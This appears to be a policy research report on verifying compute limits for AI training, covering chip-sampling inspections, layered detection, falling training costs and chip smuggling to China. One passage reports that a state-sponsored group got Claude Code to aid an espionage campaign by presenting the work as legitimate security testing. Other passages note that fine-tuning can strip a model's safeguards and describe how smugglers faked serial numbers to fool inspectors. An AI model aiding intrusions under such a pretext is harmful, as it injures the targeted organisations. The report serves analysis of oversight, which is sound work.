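The quantity r is the chance that a randomly chosen chip holds incriminating evidence. It equals the share of chips that took part in the run multiplied by the chance that such a chip saved at least one snapshot. If the overseer inspects s chips, the chance that none of them holds evidence is (1 − r)^s. The formula gives the number of chips to inspect to make this chance small enough. The factor Tm/T accounts for runs that last several monitoring periods and so go through several rounds of inspection.

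Take a threshold equal to the size of PaLM, a Google language model that took 2.56 × 10^24 operations to train, and a developer with 100,000 H100s. Shavit sets both the run and the monitoring period at 30 days, with one snapshot every ten days on average. The calculation goes as follows:

1. One H100 performs 8.64 × 10^19 operations a day, so the run needs about 29,630 chip-days. Over 30 days this is 988 chips, or 0.988% of the total.
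2. Each of those chips saves an average of three snapshots in 30 days. The chance that it saves at least one is 1 − e^(−3), or 95%.
3. A random chip is therefore incriminating with probability 0.988% × 95%, or about 0.938%.
4. For a 90% chance of detection, the overseer needs ln(0.1) / ln(1 − 0.00938), which is just over 244. Rounded up, this is 245 chips every 30 days, or about 2,980 a year.

Larger runs are much easier to catch, because they use a larger share of the chips. Shavit gives these annual numbers of inspections for a 90% chance of detection:

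| Threshold | Operations | 1,000 chips owned | 100,000 chips owned | 10 million chips owned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.14 × 10^23 | 243 | 24,300 | 2,430,000 |
| PaLM | 2.56 × 10^24 | 29 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| Projected model | 9.9 × 10^24 | 7 | 771 | 77,200 |
| Larger projected model | 1.27 × 10^26 | Too few chips for the run | 60 | 6,020 |

The number of inspections needed also depends on how certain the overseer wants to be. Raising the chance of detection in the PaLM example from 90% to 99% doubles that number. Deterrence may require far fewer inspections. The firm that refrains when its chance of punishment exceeds 20% would be deterred by 24 inspections a month, if it knew the odds and detection always led to punishment.

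Shavit's estimate is cautious in assuming that a developer uses every chip at perfect efficiency, since a real run would need more chips and be easier to find. But it also makes the more demanding assumptions that the overseer has a complete list of the developer's chips and that all of them save snapshots. The guarantee applies only to runs of at least twice the threshold, because a snapshot from the permitted part of a run is not evidence of a violation. To catch a run by the time it reached PaLM's size, the overseer would have to set the threshold at half that size and inspect about 5,960 chips a year.

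Inspectors must also be able to link a snapshot reliably to the training run that produced it. They would check the developer's transcript by repeating selected parts of the training on a computer that both sides trust. Shavit describes making this check provably secure and efficient as an open problem. Unless it is solved, a 90% chance of finding a snapshot does not mean a 90% chance of proving a violation.

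### How many inspectors would this take?

Shavit extends the calculation to the whole world. He assumes 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and a threshold close to 10^25 operations. Inspectors would need to make about 232,000 chip inspections a year to have a 90% chance of detecting a run within 30 days of its completion. If each inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, this would take about 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 active inspectors in 2021.

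The number of inspectors depends on the total computing power of all the chips, so the estimate can be updated with figures for the world's stock. Shavit's assumption amounts to 30 million H100 equivalents, where a chip three times as fast as an H100 counts as three. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, of which around 16 million were running. With 20 million, the formula gives about 154 inspectors.

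The stock has grown since then. Epoch AI also finds that the computing power of newly sold AI chips doubles about every nine months. If the total stock grew at the same rate, it would have reached about 40 million H100 equivalents by autumn 2026. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that the sites Epoch listed in July had a capacity of about 12 million H100 equivalents, or 27% of the compute deployed worldwide. This implies a total of about 44 million, although the 12 million includes some sites still under construction.

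| World stock in H100 equivalents | Basis | Inspectors for runs near 10^25 | Inspectors for runs near 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million | Shavit's assumption in 2023 | 232 | 23 |
| 20 million | Chips sold by the end of 2025 | 154 | 15 |
| 40 million | End-2025 stock doubled | 309 | 31 |
| 44 million | Implied by Liang's figures | 340 | 34 |

All these stock figures are rough. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives most of its estimates an uncertainty range of about a factor of two and does not subtract retired chips. Still, Shavit's conclusion that a nuclear-style inspectorate would be large enough holds up for now, though it might not last. If the stock keeps growing by about 2.5 times a year, as recent chip sales have, the number of inspectors needed for the same threshold would rise from 309 to about 1,930 in two years. Raising the threshold along with the stock would keep the number steady,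 but smaller runs would then escape inspection.

The estimate of 1,000 chips per inspector is also a guess, made before anyone had tried such inspections. It leaves out the specialists who would check transcripts and the cost of the trusted computers they would use.

A training run of 10^25 operations is no longer conspicuous at a large developer. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 1.74 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. A run of 10^25 operations spread over 30 days could fit on 0.22% of them. A 90% chance of catching it would require about 1,100 chip inspections a month, or roughly 13 full-time inspectors for OpenAI alone.

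### What engineers have built since 2023

Much of the hardware for Shavit's scheme remains a proposal. Three years later, Ansari wrote that checks on training transcripts were still at the research stage, as were devices that would give an overseer a trustworthy count of a chip's operations. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for operations, memory use and traffic between chips, but its designers intended them for debugging, not as evidence against the chip's owner. The H100 can also run code in a protected area and prove which software it is running, but Ansari reports that this did not yet work across several chips at once.

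Progress may be slow even with enough money. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip controls, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use. Scher and Thiergart describe a possible shortcut, attaching a secure processor to existing chips. In 2024 they thought one version could be ready for use in less than two years, but Ansari's 2026 survey still rated such devices as needing research and development.

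Rahman and Tajdari's classifier fills one gap in Shavit's original scheme. Shavit had no straightforward way to tell whether a chip was training a model or doing other work, such as climate modelling, and so expected to exempt some chips from the logging requirement. The scheme's guarantee would not cover those chips. A trustworthy classifier could check whether they were really doing other work, but like the rest of the scheme, this still depends on tamper-resistant hardware.

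### Combining several methods

An overseer can combine several methods. Baker and colleagues describe six "largely independent" layers: security features inside chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, sensors that measure quantities such as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work. They think a full version of any one layer could verify compliance on its own. Several partial layers together could also give a high chance of detection.

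If the layers fail independently, the chance that a violation escapes all of them is the product of the chances that it escapes each one. Six layers that each detect 30% of violations would together miss 0.7^6, or about 12%, and detect about 88%.

The layers together detect fewer violations if they share a weakness. Suppose that 25% of forbidden runs take place where none of the six layers can detect them, and that each layer independently detects 40% of the rest. Each layer still detects 30% of all violations, but together they now detect only 72%. Adding more layers of the same kind could never raise this above 75%. If all six layers miss exactly the same violations, together they detect 30%, the same as one layer.

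Some of the proposed layers share weaknesses. Security features, traffic readers and power sensors all depend on the overseer knowing which chips to monitor, so chips missing from the registry could escape all three. A whistleblower might still report them. A fairly weak method that fails for different reasons can therefore add more than a better version of an existing method. But whistleblowing is not fully independent of the technical methods, since a state that controls a data centre may also control the staff who would have to speak up.

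The personnel layers could provide some assurance with relatively little preparation. But Baker and colleagues warn that developers will probably be able to get around the layers on and near the chip until researchers make substantial progress. Multiplying six hoped-for detection rates would therefore not give today's probability of detection.

### The problem of false alarms

Even an accurate method produces mostly false alarms when violations are rare. Suppose an overseer screens 10,000 large workloads a year, of which five are forbidden. The method flags 95% of the forbidden workloads and 1% of the permitted ones. It produces

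- 5 × 95% = 4.75 true alerts, and
- 9,995 × 1% = 99.95 false ones.

The overseer gets about 105 alerts, of which only about five are real, so a developer whose workload triggers an alert is about 95% likely to be innocent. If the overseer punished everyone it flagged, it would punish about 20 compliant developers for every violator, and other developers would have less reason to comply.

Rahman and Tajdari's measured error rates would give a worse ratio. If the 10,000 workloads were all in data centres where training is forbidden, and five were training anyway, a classifier with 98.9% detection and 3.06% false alarms would find nearly all five but also raise about 306 false alerts. Rahman and Tajdari point out that the alarm threshold is adjustable. A regulator looking for covert training might accept more false alerts to catch more runs, while a cloud company might prefer to avoid flagging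 honest customers.

Using several layers of monitoring can increase or reduce false alerts. If each of six independent layers wrongly flags 1% of permitted workloads, and the overseer investigates whenever any layer raises an alert, false alerts rise from about 100 with one layer to about 585. If the overseer instead screens workloads with one method and checks the suspicious ones with an independent, equally accurate method, only about one false alert remains. The second check would also miss some violations, lowering the overall detection rate from 95% to 90%. A cheap remote check followed by a physical inspection would therefore be reasonable, provided the two methods are unlikely to misread the same workload.

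### Why intent is harder to see than scale

The calculations above assume that an overseer can recognise a forbidden run once it has found one. This is easiest when the rule concerns the run's size, because chip-hours, power use and snapshots are evidence of how much computation took place. They are much weaker evidence of what the developer meant to do with the result. Harmful and harmless training may look identical from outside the data centre because they use the same chips.

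A full training transcript would reveal more. Shavit suggests that inspectors could check whether the training data contained code for exploiting software flaws, or test what the finished model can do. But a company that defends computer networks might use the same data and build a similar model, so inspectors could establish that a model was capable of causing harm without establishing that anyone wanted it to. Baker and colleagues argue more generally that confirming compliance with a technical rule, such as a compute limit or a maximum score on a risk test, does not establish that the rule addresses the danger.

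Overseers can partly avoid the difficulty of detecting malicious intent by making it an offence to hide a large training run or conduct one without a licence, whatever its purpose. They then look for undeclared computation instead. This does not cover a malicious developer who declares the run, gives a plausible purpose and keeps within the technical limits. A small run might not require a declaration, and the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling.

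Intent is most visible in what people write and say to each other. An engineer who has read the plan for a project may know the project's purpose long before an inspector could infer it from a chip. Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work are therefore the most promising ways to detect malicious intent, though their detection rates are the hardest to estimate.

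## How high is the hardware barrier, and how long will it last?

The cost of AI hardware matters to the case for monitoring in two ways. It keeps out most people who might want to train a dangerous model, which is denial rather than deterrence. It also means that anyone who can train such a model needs a site large enough for an overseer to find. Both effects weaken if training becomes cheaper, because more actors can afford it and each needs a smaller site. If developers learn to spread one training run over many small sites, the project becomes harder to detect but no cheaper.

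Barnett and Scher (2025) write in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that rival governments can probably see each other's AI projects fairly well today, when the most capable models take many thousands of advanced chips to train, but that this could change.

### What a frontier training run needs

Developers seldom publish the size or price of a training run, so outsiders rely on rough figures. *The Closing Window* says a frontier model requires 10,000 or 100,000 chips. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, says training a leading model costs tens or hundreds of millions of dollars and also requires an excellent team and months of research.

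A run of 10^26 operations fits both descriptions. It takes about 1.16 million chip-days on H100s at perfect efficiency, but chips in a real run spend much of their time waiting for data from each other. Suppose the developer achieves 40% of the theoretical speed and wants to finish in 90 days. It then needs about 32,000 chips. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, and according to Epoch AI a data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips, so the run would use about 45 megawatts. If chips rent for $2 an hour, the bill is about $140 million. The same assumptions give these figures for other sizes:

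| Size of run (operations) | H100s for 90 days | Power | Chip rental |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 320 | 0.45 megawatts | $1.4 million |
| 10^25 | 3,200 | 4.5 megawatts | $14 million |
| 10^26 | 32,000 | 45 megawatts | $140 million |
| 10^27 | 320,000 | 450 megawatts | $1.4 billion |

A criminal gang might raise $1.4 million but probably not $140 million. The smallest run in the table would fit on 40 eight-chip servers, which an overseer could easily miss. At 10^25 operations, a rich criminal organisation might be able to pay, but it would still need a small data centre or a very large cloud account. The hardware requirement could therefore help an overseer find a project of that size even when it no longer keeps such organisations out.

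These prices leave out staff, data and failed experiments. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went on experiments and other research, not on final training runs. A developer that already knows which methods work can skip many of those experiments, so the barrier is lower for a follower than for a pioneer. The barrier is also low for the largest companies. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, and the 10^26 run above would have occupied less than 2% of the chips OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

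The hardware barrier stops most governments too. Homeland Security News Wire's *AI, China, and the New Risks to U.S. Security*, an interview with Matan Chorev of the American research organisation RAND, describes emerging powers as lacking the combination of chips, capital, talent and energy that frontier AI requires. Their failure to build such systems is therefore not evidence that monitoring deters them.

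### Who owns the chips

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* reports that Google alone holds about a quarter of all the compute sold since 2022. Most of that compute comes from chips Google designed itself. With these five companies' cooperation, an overseer could monitor most of the world's AI hardware, including much of what OpenAI and Anthropic rent.

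The share of compute outside the five companies fell from 37% to 29%, but the amount probably rose. If the world's stock grew by a factor of 2.5 each year, as recent chip sales have, it increased about fivefold over those 21 months, and the compute outside the five companies roughly quadrupled. About 20 million H100 equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025, and 29% of that is 5.8 million. That would be enough for about 180 simultaneous runs of 10^26 operations, if the owners pooled it efficiently.

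Much of this compute belongs to well-known AI developers, cloud companies and Chinese firms, which an overseer could at least name. However, Epoch AI attributes a significant minority of all compute to "Other" customers outside those groups. It also notes that Nvidia's four or five largest customers provided only about half of its data-centre revenue between 2024 and 2026, with the rest coming from a longer list of buyers. Sales figures also do not show where smuggled chips end up.

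If an overseer is trying to prevent even one forbidden run, the number of untracked chips matters more than their share of the total. *The Closing Window* makes this point and suggests selling fewer chips directly to small buyers and instead offering them remote access to chips in large data centres. Small customers could still use AI hardware, but the chips would stay where inspectors could find them.

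The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* put the power demand of the world's AI chips at over 10 gigawatts in January 2026. The 45 megawatts of a 10^26 run are less than half of one percent of that.

### How fast the compute requirement falls

The hardware barrier to any particular capability falls over time. According to *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), the computing for OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the price. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained a total of 56 models with more compute than GPT-3.

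Better hardware explains part of this, and better training methods explain the rest. Researchers measure the contribution of methods by how much less compute a developer needs each year to reach the same performance. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that the compute needed for language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, or fell roughly threefold each year. Newer estimates of the annual reduction are higher, at about sixfold or between 16-fold and 60-fold. *The Closing Window* therefore gives a range of threefold to 60-fold a year.

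The differences matter a great deal. If the requirement falls by a factor of g each year, it takes ln(10)/ln(g) years to fall to a tenth. For a capability that takes 10^26 operations today, constant rates would give these times:

| Yearly reduction | Below 10^25 operations | Below 10^24 operations | Within reach of one H100 running for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 8.2 years |
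| 6-fold | 1.3 years | 2.6 years | 5.0 years |
| 16-fold | 10 months | 1.7 years | 3.2 years |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 1.1 years | 2.2 years |

The last column again assumes 40% efficiency. It extends the trends far beyond what researchers have observed, so it is better read as a warning about compounding than as a forecast. The threefold rate has the longest record. Mosaic's claim implies that the price fell about 3.2-fold a year, which is close to the bottom of the range even though it includes cheaper hardware. However, this is one company's claim about one model.

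Part of the disagreement may be about which compute savings to count. A follower can save compute by using better data or by learning from a stronger model's answers, even if neither would help the leading developer. An estimate of how soon small actors will catch up should include these savings, but an estimate of how fast the frontier moves might leave them out. Some new methods may also help large training runs more than small ones, in which case small actors would gain less than the table implies.

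The fall in the compute needed to reach a given capability is a particular problem for laws with a fixed compute threshold. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. In seven months to about two years, a model as capable as one trained with 10^26 operations today could be trained with few enough to escape that presumption. The American order that set a threshold of 10^26 operations is no longer in force.

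A legislature could keep lowering the threshold, but this would make inspections much more expensive. With a fixed threshold near 10^25, Shavit's sampling scheme would need about 1,930 inspectors in two years' time. If the threshold had to fall threefold each year, the scheme would need about 17,400 inspectors and would cover many more harmless runs.

### When size stops being a guide

Developers can also get more out of a model after training by letting it reason for longer or try a problem many times. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, suggests that with these methods, a capability that would otherwise require 10^26 training operations may need only 10^24. All the threshold rules he examined ignore computing done after training. But running a model this way can take substantial computing, and *The Closing Window* notes that dangerous amounts may be feasible only in large data centres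 that an overseer already monitors. In that case, developers would need less computing for training, but the finished system would still not be easy to hide.

If developers learn to train one model efficiently across many small clusters, known as distributed training, they will still need the same chips and electricity, or somewhat more, but no single site will look suspicious. *The Closing Window* discusses government responses such as limiting the memory or number of chips in an unmonitored cluster, asking internet providers to look for unusual data traffic, or leaving the search to intelligence agencies. But lower limits would bring more small owners under supervision, and a competent developer might disguise the traffic.

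### Published models

An actor who only wants to use a capable model can download an open-weight one. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. This is an average based on general performance, so the lag for a particular dangerous skill could be longer or shorter.

*The Closing Window* puts the size of the leading open models at about one terabyte. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so two eight-chip servers can hold one of these models with some room for its working memory. By comparison, training at 10^26 operations took 32,000 chips in the example above.

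Smaller models then bring similar abilities to ordinary computers. Ansari describes this compression as one of the main ways capability escapes rules on training. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that a single gaming graphics card could run models as good as the best ones from about a year earlier, though small models may do better on standard tests than in practice.

For an actor who only needs to use a model, four months is a better measure of the barrier than the 2.1 years it takes for training compute to fall tenfold at the slowest rate. Still, only a developer with a lot of hardware can produce a near-frontier open model, so an overseer has few publishers to deal with, and they work in the open. The overseer must reach them before publication, since nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

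### How malicious actors obtain AI capability

Besides using a published model as it is, an actor can obtain AI capability without a large training run in four main ways, each of which leaves different traces. The actor can misuse a model that a company runs on its own servers, modify an open-weight model, steal a model's weights, or train a smaller model on the answers of a better one.

Misusing a hosted model requires almost no hardware, but the company hosting it can see the requests. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that GTG-1002, a group it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state, had used its Claude Code programming tool in an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations and had broken into a few of them. The attackers persuaded the model to help by presenting the work as legitimate security testing, and Anthropic closed their accounts after it noticed the activity.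 They used another organisation's model even though a state-sponsored group could presumably obtain far more computing power than a gang.

An actor who modifies an open-weight model can avoid this supervision. Ansari finds that further training can remove the safeguards inside a model, although controls on the platform that runs it may survive. Those controls don't apply to someone who runs the model on their own hardware.

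Stealing a frontier model would spare the thief the expense of training one. Toner thinks the weights of a leading model probably fill several terabytes, which makes stealing them difficult but possible. The successful thefts she describes involved other secrets. In 2023 an attacker got into OpenAI's internal messages and took information about its methods, and in 2026 hackers took four terabytes from Mercor, a company that supplies training data. A developer with stolen methods still needs chips, but fewer of them. Methods are also hard to protect, because an important idea may fit into a sentence. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count 44 ways such ideas can leak, many of which involve people rather than computers.

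Distillation means training a model on another model's answers. Companies use it legitimately to make smaller versions of their own models. In a 2026 report cited by Toner, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using over 24,000 accounts and 16 million interactions to distil its models. This broke Anthropic's terms of service, but it is not malicious development unless the resulting model is meant for serious harm or building it breaks a rule. Distillation replaces only part of a training run, and Toner thinks it is unlikely to be the only reason Chinese developers keep up with American ones.

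Companies that publish reports of this kind see only their own services, so the reports do not show how many malicious actors train their own models. Anthropic could catch GTG-1002 because the group used Claude, but it could not have noticed a group that ran an open-weight model on its own hardware or trained one in secret. The cases do show that existing models are useful to attackers, who therefore have less reason to pay for a training run.

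Like cloud providers, companies that supervise their users have trouble establishing who the customer is. Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* cites a report that OpenAI and Google had supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The parent companies are on a Pentagon list of firms with likely military ties, but supplying the subsidiaries was legal because the restrictions did not cover them. OpenAI later suspended users affiliated with Alibaba over suspected distillation. According to RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026), technical defences alone are unlikely to stop the practice because they do not change the incentives for it.

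### How long controls can hold

*The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND paper, models what happens to controls on dangerous AI as costs fall. In the model, actors acquire a capability if it is worth more to them than it costs, so each fall in the cost brings in more actors. Their number eventually exceeds what the authorities will tolerate, and the authorities have to spend more and more on enforcement. The controls can therefore weaken even if nobody changes the policy. Sytsma finds that they fail only if three conditions hold at once, and that policy can influence two of these.

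An example with invented numbers shows how such a process could unfold. Suppose a capability costs $100 million, and the number of actors willing to pay for it is 500 divided by its cost in millions of dollars. Five actors are therefore willing to pay for it today, and the authorities tolerate all five. Preventing each additional actor from acquiring it costs $1 million a year, and the enforcement budget is $100 million.

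If the cost falls threefold a year, then after 2.1 years 50 actors want the capability and enforcement costs $45 million. After about 2.8 years, 105 actors want it and enforcement uses up the budget. The controls in this example would last if the cost stopped falling, if the authorities accepted more owners, or if enforcement became cheap enough.

Suppose that export controls double the cost of acquiring the capability. This excludes some actors at first, but if the cost falls threefold each year, it returns to its old level in less than eight months. If it falls 16-fold each year, this takes three months. This is why Sytsma regards export controls and cloud access rules as ways to gain time. They mainly influence actors who are close to deciding that the capability is worth the price, and make little difference to a rich state or to a gang that could not afford it anyway.

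Sytsma recommends enforcement methods whose cost grows slowly with the number of actors. In the example, a monitoring system that cost $90 million a year however many actors there were would never exceed the budget. Such a system would still have to work against small sites, so Sytsma also wants governments to use the time they have to protect the later steps between a model and the harm. For a biological weapon, these might include obtaining materials and laboratory equipment, which could remain scarce after the AI model becomes easy to obtain.

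Controls can also push users toward models that can't be monitored. RAND's *Buying Time Against AI Proliferation* (2026) models users who choose between channels that society can monitor and channels it cannot. Suppose a hosted model costs a user 10 and an equally good open-weight model costs 15 to run. If identity checks add 3 to the cost of the hosted model, the user stays with it. If they add 7, the open-weight model becomes cheaper and the user switches to it, out of the overseer's view. An overseer that wants visibility therefore has a reason to keep monitored access cheap and pleasant to use, and to add costs to the alternatives instead.

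### Changes that governments cannot undo

*The Closing Window* asks whether governments that later decided to restrain AI would still be able to. Its author, Peter Barnett, works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to frontier development. He identifies 15 developments that could take the option away and judges how easily governments could reverse each:

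| Reversal | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | More efficient training methods; new kinds of AI or heavier computing at the time of use; the creation or release of a catastrophically dangerous model; the release of autonomous models |
| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips or of new production; distributed training; failed restrictions on research; social dependence on AI; geopolitical change |
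| Possible | Subversion of chip monitoring; political influence of AI companies; states' refusal of inspections; weak enforcement |

Barnett argues from this pattern that governments should act early. They can repair a weak inspection agency later, but they cannot make researchers forget a method, and they may be unable to prove to a rival that every copy of a dangerous model is gone. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, so governments may get no warning before it is too late to act.

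The same uncertainty could be an argument for waiting, since early restrictions might prove unnecessary. Barnett responds that his immediate proposals impose little burden. They include tracking chips, keeping chip production concentrated and developing monitoring equipment, none of which stops anybody from building AI. He expects that a halt lasting more than a few months would also need restrictions on research. This is because efficiency gains reduce the compute requirement within three months by about 24% at the threefold rate and 64% at the 60-fold rate.

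Such restrictions would shift monitoring from chips to people. Relatively few researchers can advance frontier AI, and a government might find it hard to recruit them for a secret project without anyone noticing. Monitoring researchers could remain useful after the hardware barrier is gone, unless AI systems learn to do the research themselves.

### Will the most dangerous systems stay expensive?

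Falling costs may not put the most dangerous systems within everyone's reach, because better methods also help the leading developers. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year, and the compute used in the largest training runs grows fourfold a year, as it did when it was doubling every six months. A group that can afford only a tenth of the compute in today's largest run would match today's frontier in about 2.1 years. By then, the leaders' effective compute (compute adjusted for better methods) would have grown about 180-fold. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* therefore expects controls on models near the frontier to remain more feasible than controls on a fixed level of capability.

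Whether this is reassuring depends on the kind of harm. A model that finds software flaws becomes less dangerous once defenders have used a better model to find and repair the same flaws. But a model that helps a terrorist make a pathogen remains as dangerous even if someone else has a better one, unless vaccines or other defences have also improved. The hardware barrier could therefore protect against some threats for much longer than against others.

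The leaders' advantage might also shrink. Epoch AI points out that the top laboratories could soon use a much larger share of the world's compute, after which their compute could grow only about as fast as chip production. Companies already spend nearly $1 trillion a year on AI infrastructure and equipment, so further acceleration would require dramatic economic changes. If the largest runs stopped growing while methods kept improving, followers would still reach each capability at the same time as before, but defenders would have a smaller lead.

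Tests could show which view is right for a given danger. Each year, researchers could give the same hazardous task to the frontier models and to the best models that run on one or two servers, and measure how much each helps people without specialist training. If the small models reached the level that experts consider sufficient for mass harm, the hardware barrier would no longer protect against that threat, even if frontier models were far ahead. For cyberattacks, a more informative test would compare the time defenders need to repair flaws found by a new frontier model with the roughly four months before an open-weight model catches up. Investigators could also record the age and size of the models used in serious attacks to learn whether attackers need frontier models.

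## What has monitoring deterred in AI so far?

The closest thing to a direct test is the US ban on selling advanced AI chips to China. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced the ban in October 2022 and tightened it a year later. The ban restricts who may have the chips rather than what they may train, and many of the buyers probably want them for ordinary commercial AI. Still, a smuggler must weigh a large profit against some chance of punishment, which is the choice that deterrence theory describes.

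### How many chips reached China

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), by the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), estimates that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips to China in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. CNAS simulated two smuggling routes many times with different assumptions. In one, shell companies buy small batches from resellers in third countries and ship them on. In the other, smugglers set up a real cloud company as a front, buy in bulk from server makers and pass on part of the stock. CNAS also found 132 listings for banned chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' stock figures implied about 100,000 H100s, but CNAS considers these data patchy and probably unreliable.

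Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) extends the estimate to the end of 2025. It puts the total between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents, with a median of 660,000. The median would be about a third of China's AI compute and 3% of the world's. A 90-day training run of 10^26 operations takes about 32,000 H100s, so even the low estimate would be enough for nine such runs at once if one developer could collect them all.

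Epoch AI estimated the figure in two ways. The first method starts with chips that prosecutors or journalists say left the legal supply chain, which total nearly 300,000 H100 equivalents. Epoch AI lowers this number because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived, then raises it to account for undetected smuggling. The second multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sells. For 2024, it assumes between 38 and 150 dealers, most selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year, and adds an allowance for buyers who bypass dealers.

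| Estimate | Period | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| Epoch AI, from chips leaving the supply chain | To the end of 2025 | 530,000 H100 equivalents | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Epoch AI, from sales inside China | To the end of 2025 | 700,000 H100 equivalents | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Epoch AI, combined | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100 equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

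The estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent. Epoch AI's model of sales inside China is partly based on the CNAS model, and all the estimates rely on much of the same journalism.

Two cases make up about 90% of the compute in Epoch AI's list of allegations. In the larger one, US prosecutors accused people associated with the server maker Super Micro of helping to divert about $2.5 billion worth of servers to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, of which Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that Nvidia counted every chip. If the roughly 50,000 uncatalogued processors have an innocent explanation, the alleged total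 falls from about 280,000 H100 equivalents to 170,000.

*Geopolitics of AI*, from Epoch AI, reports that Chinese customs records show $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysian records show only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, though two countries' trade figures can also differ for reasons other than smuggling.

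### What risk did a smuggler run?

Epoch AI assumes that about a quarter of chip smuggling is detected, with a plausible range of 10% to 80%. Nobody has measured the rate, so this is a guess based partly on estimated detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). Detection also tends to come late. Investigators who catch a regular smuggler can uncover earlier shipments, but by then those chips are in China.

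Prosecutors in the United States or Singapore have brought criminal charges in six of the twelve cases on Epoch AI's list for 2024 and 2025. Most of the others come from people who described their business to journalists. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* describes two of the American prosecutions. The first, from November 2025, concerns chips sent through Thailand and Malaysia. In the second, from March 2026, three people face charges over billions of dollars' worth of chips. Singapore charged three men over servers worth $390 million. CNAS notes that China's long history of smuggling American technology has rarely led to criminal or civil penalties.

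The six cases with charges account for about 57% of the compute on Epoch AI's list. If the same share of all detected smuggling leads to charges, a smuggled chip had about a 14% chance of being part of a criminal case, or between 6% and 45% across Epoch AI's range of detection rates. An individual smuggler's risk could be quite different, because one huge scheme dominates the calculation and charges do not always lead to conviction.

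The profits help explain why such a risk might not deter. One dealer, Leslie Zhou, reportedly resold servers for $103 million that had cost about $50 million, for a margin of roughly $50 million before expenses. CNAS says that each documented case from 2024 could have led to penalties of over $200 million. With a gain of $50 million and a penalty of $200 million, the deterrence condition requires a chance of punishment above 20% if punishment also takes away the gain, or above 25% if the smuggler keeps it. At a 14% chance, the penalty would have to exceed about $300 million even if the smuggler also lost the gain.

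Many smugglers have far less to lose. Erich Grunewald, a researcher quoted in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, describes shell companies in Malaysia and elsewhere that import chips legally, send them on under new labels and then disappear. Dealers inside China have even less to fear, because selling the banned chips is legal there. Prison is a serious threat to an employee in California or Singapore, but not to a buyer in Shenzhen who never leaves China.

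A smuggler's cumulative risk of being caught rises with each shipment. Someone who sends one shipment a week, with a 2% chance of detection each time, has about a 65% chance of being caught within a year. But the smuggler might collect tens of millions of dollars before being caught, and might consider only the 2% risk when deciding whether to send the next shipment.

The enforcement budget was small compared with the smuggling trade. When CNAS wrote, BIS had an annual budget of $191 million, of which it spent about $55 million enforcing export controls of every kind. Smugglers probably made about $140 million from just three reported cases. The White House had asked Congress to raise BIS's total budget to $313 million.

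### What the smuggling shows about deterrence

The export ban tested deterrence when detection was weak. For most of the period, neither Nvidia nor BIS could tell where a chip was after a customer took delivery. The results therefore provide little evidence of how smugglers would behave if every chip had to report its location, but they show that a legal ban and occasional prosecutions were not enough to stop a large and profitable trade.

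Some visible checks existed, and smugglers prepared for them. Smugglers who received notice of an inspection copied the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China and attached them to other machines, according to a 2024 investigation by the news site The Information, which the policy analyst Gregory Allen cites in written testimony to the House science committee. Prosecutors in the Super Micro case describe a similar trick with dummy servers. Announcing an inspection's date lets smugglers choose what the inspector will see, so game theorists recommend announcing only the probability of one.

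Smugglers relabelled shipments as tea or toys and bought through several layers of companies, which suggests that they took detection seriously enough to spend money on avoiding it. Monitoring changed their methods, but they kept breaking the rule.

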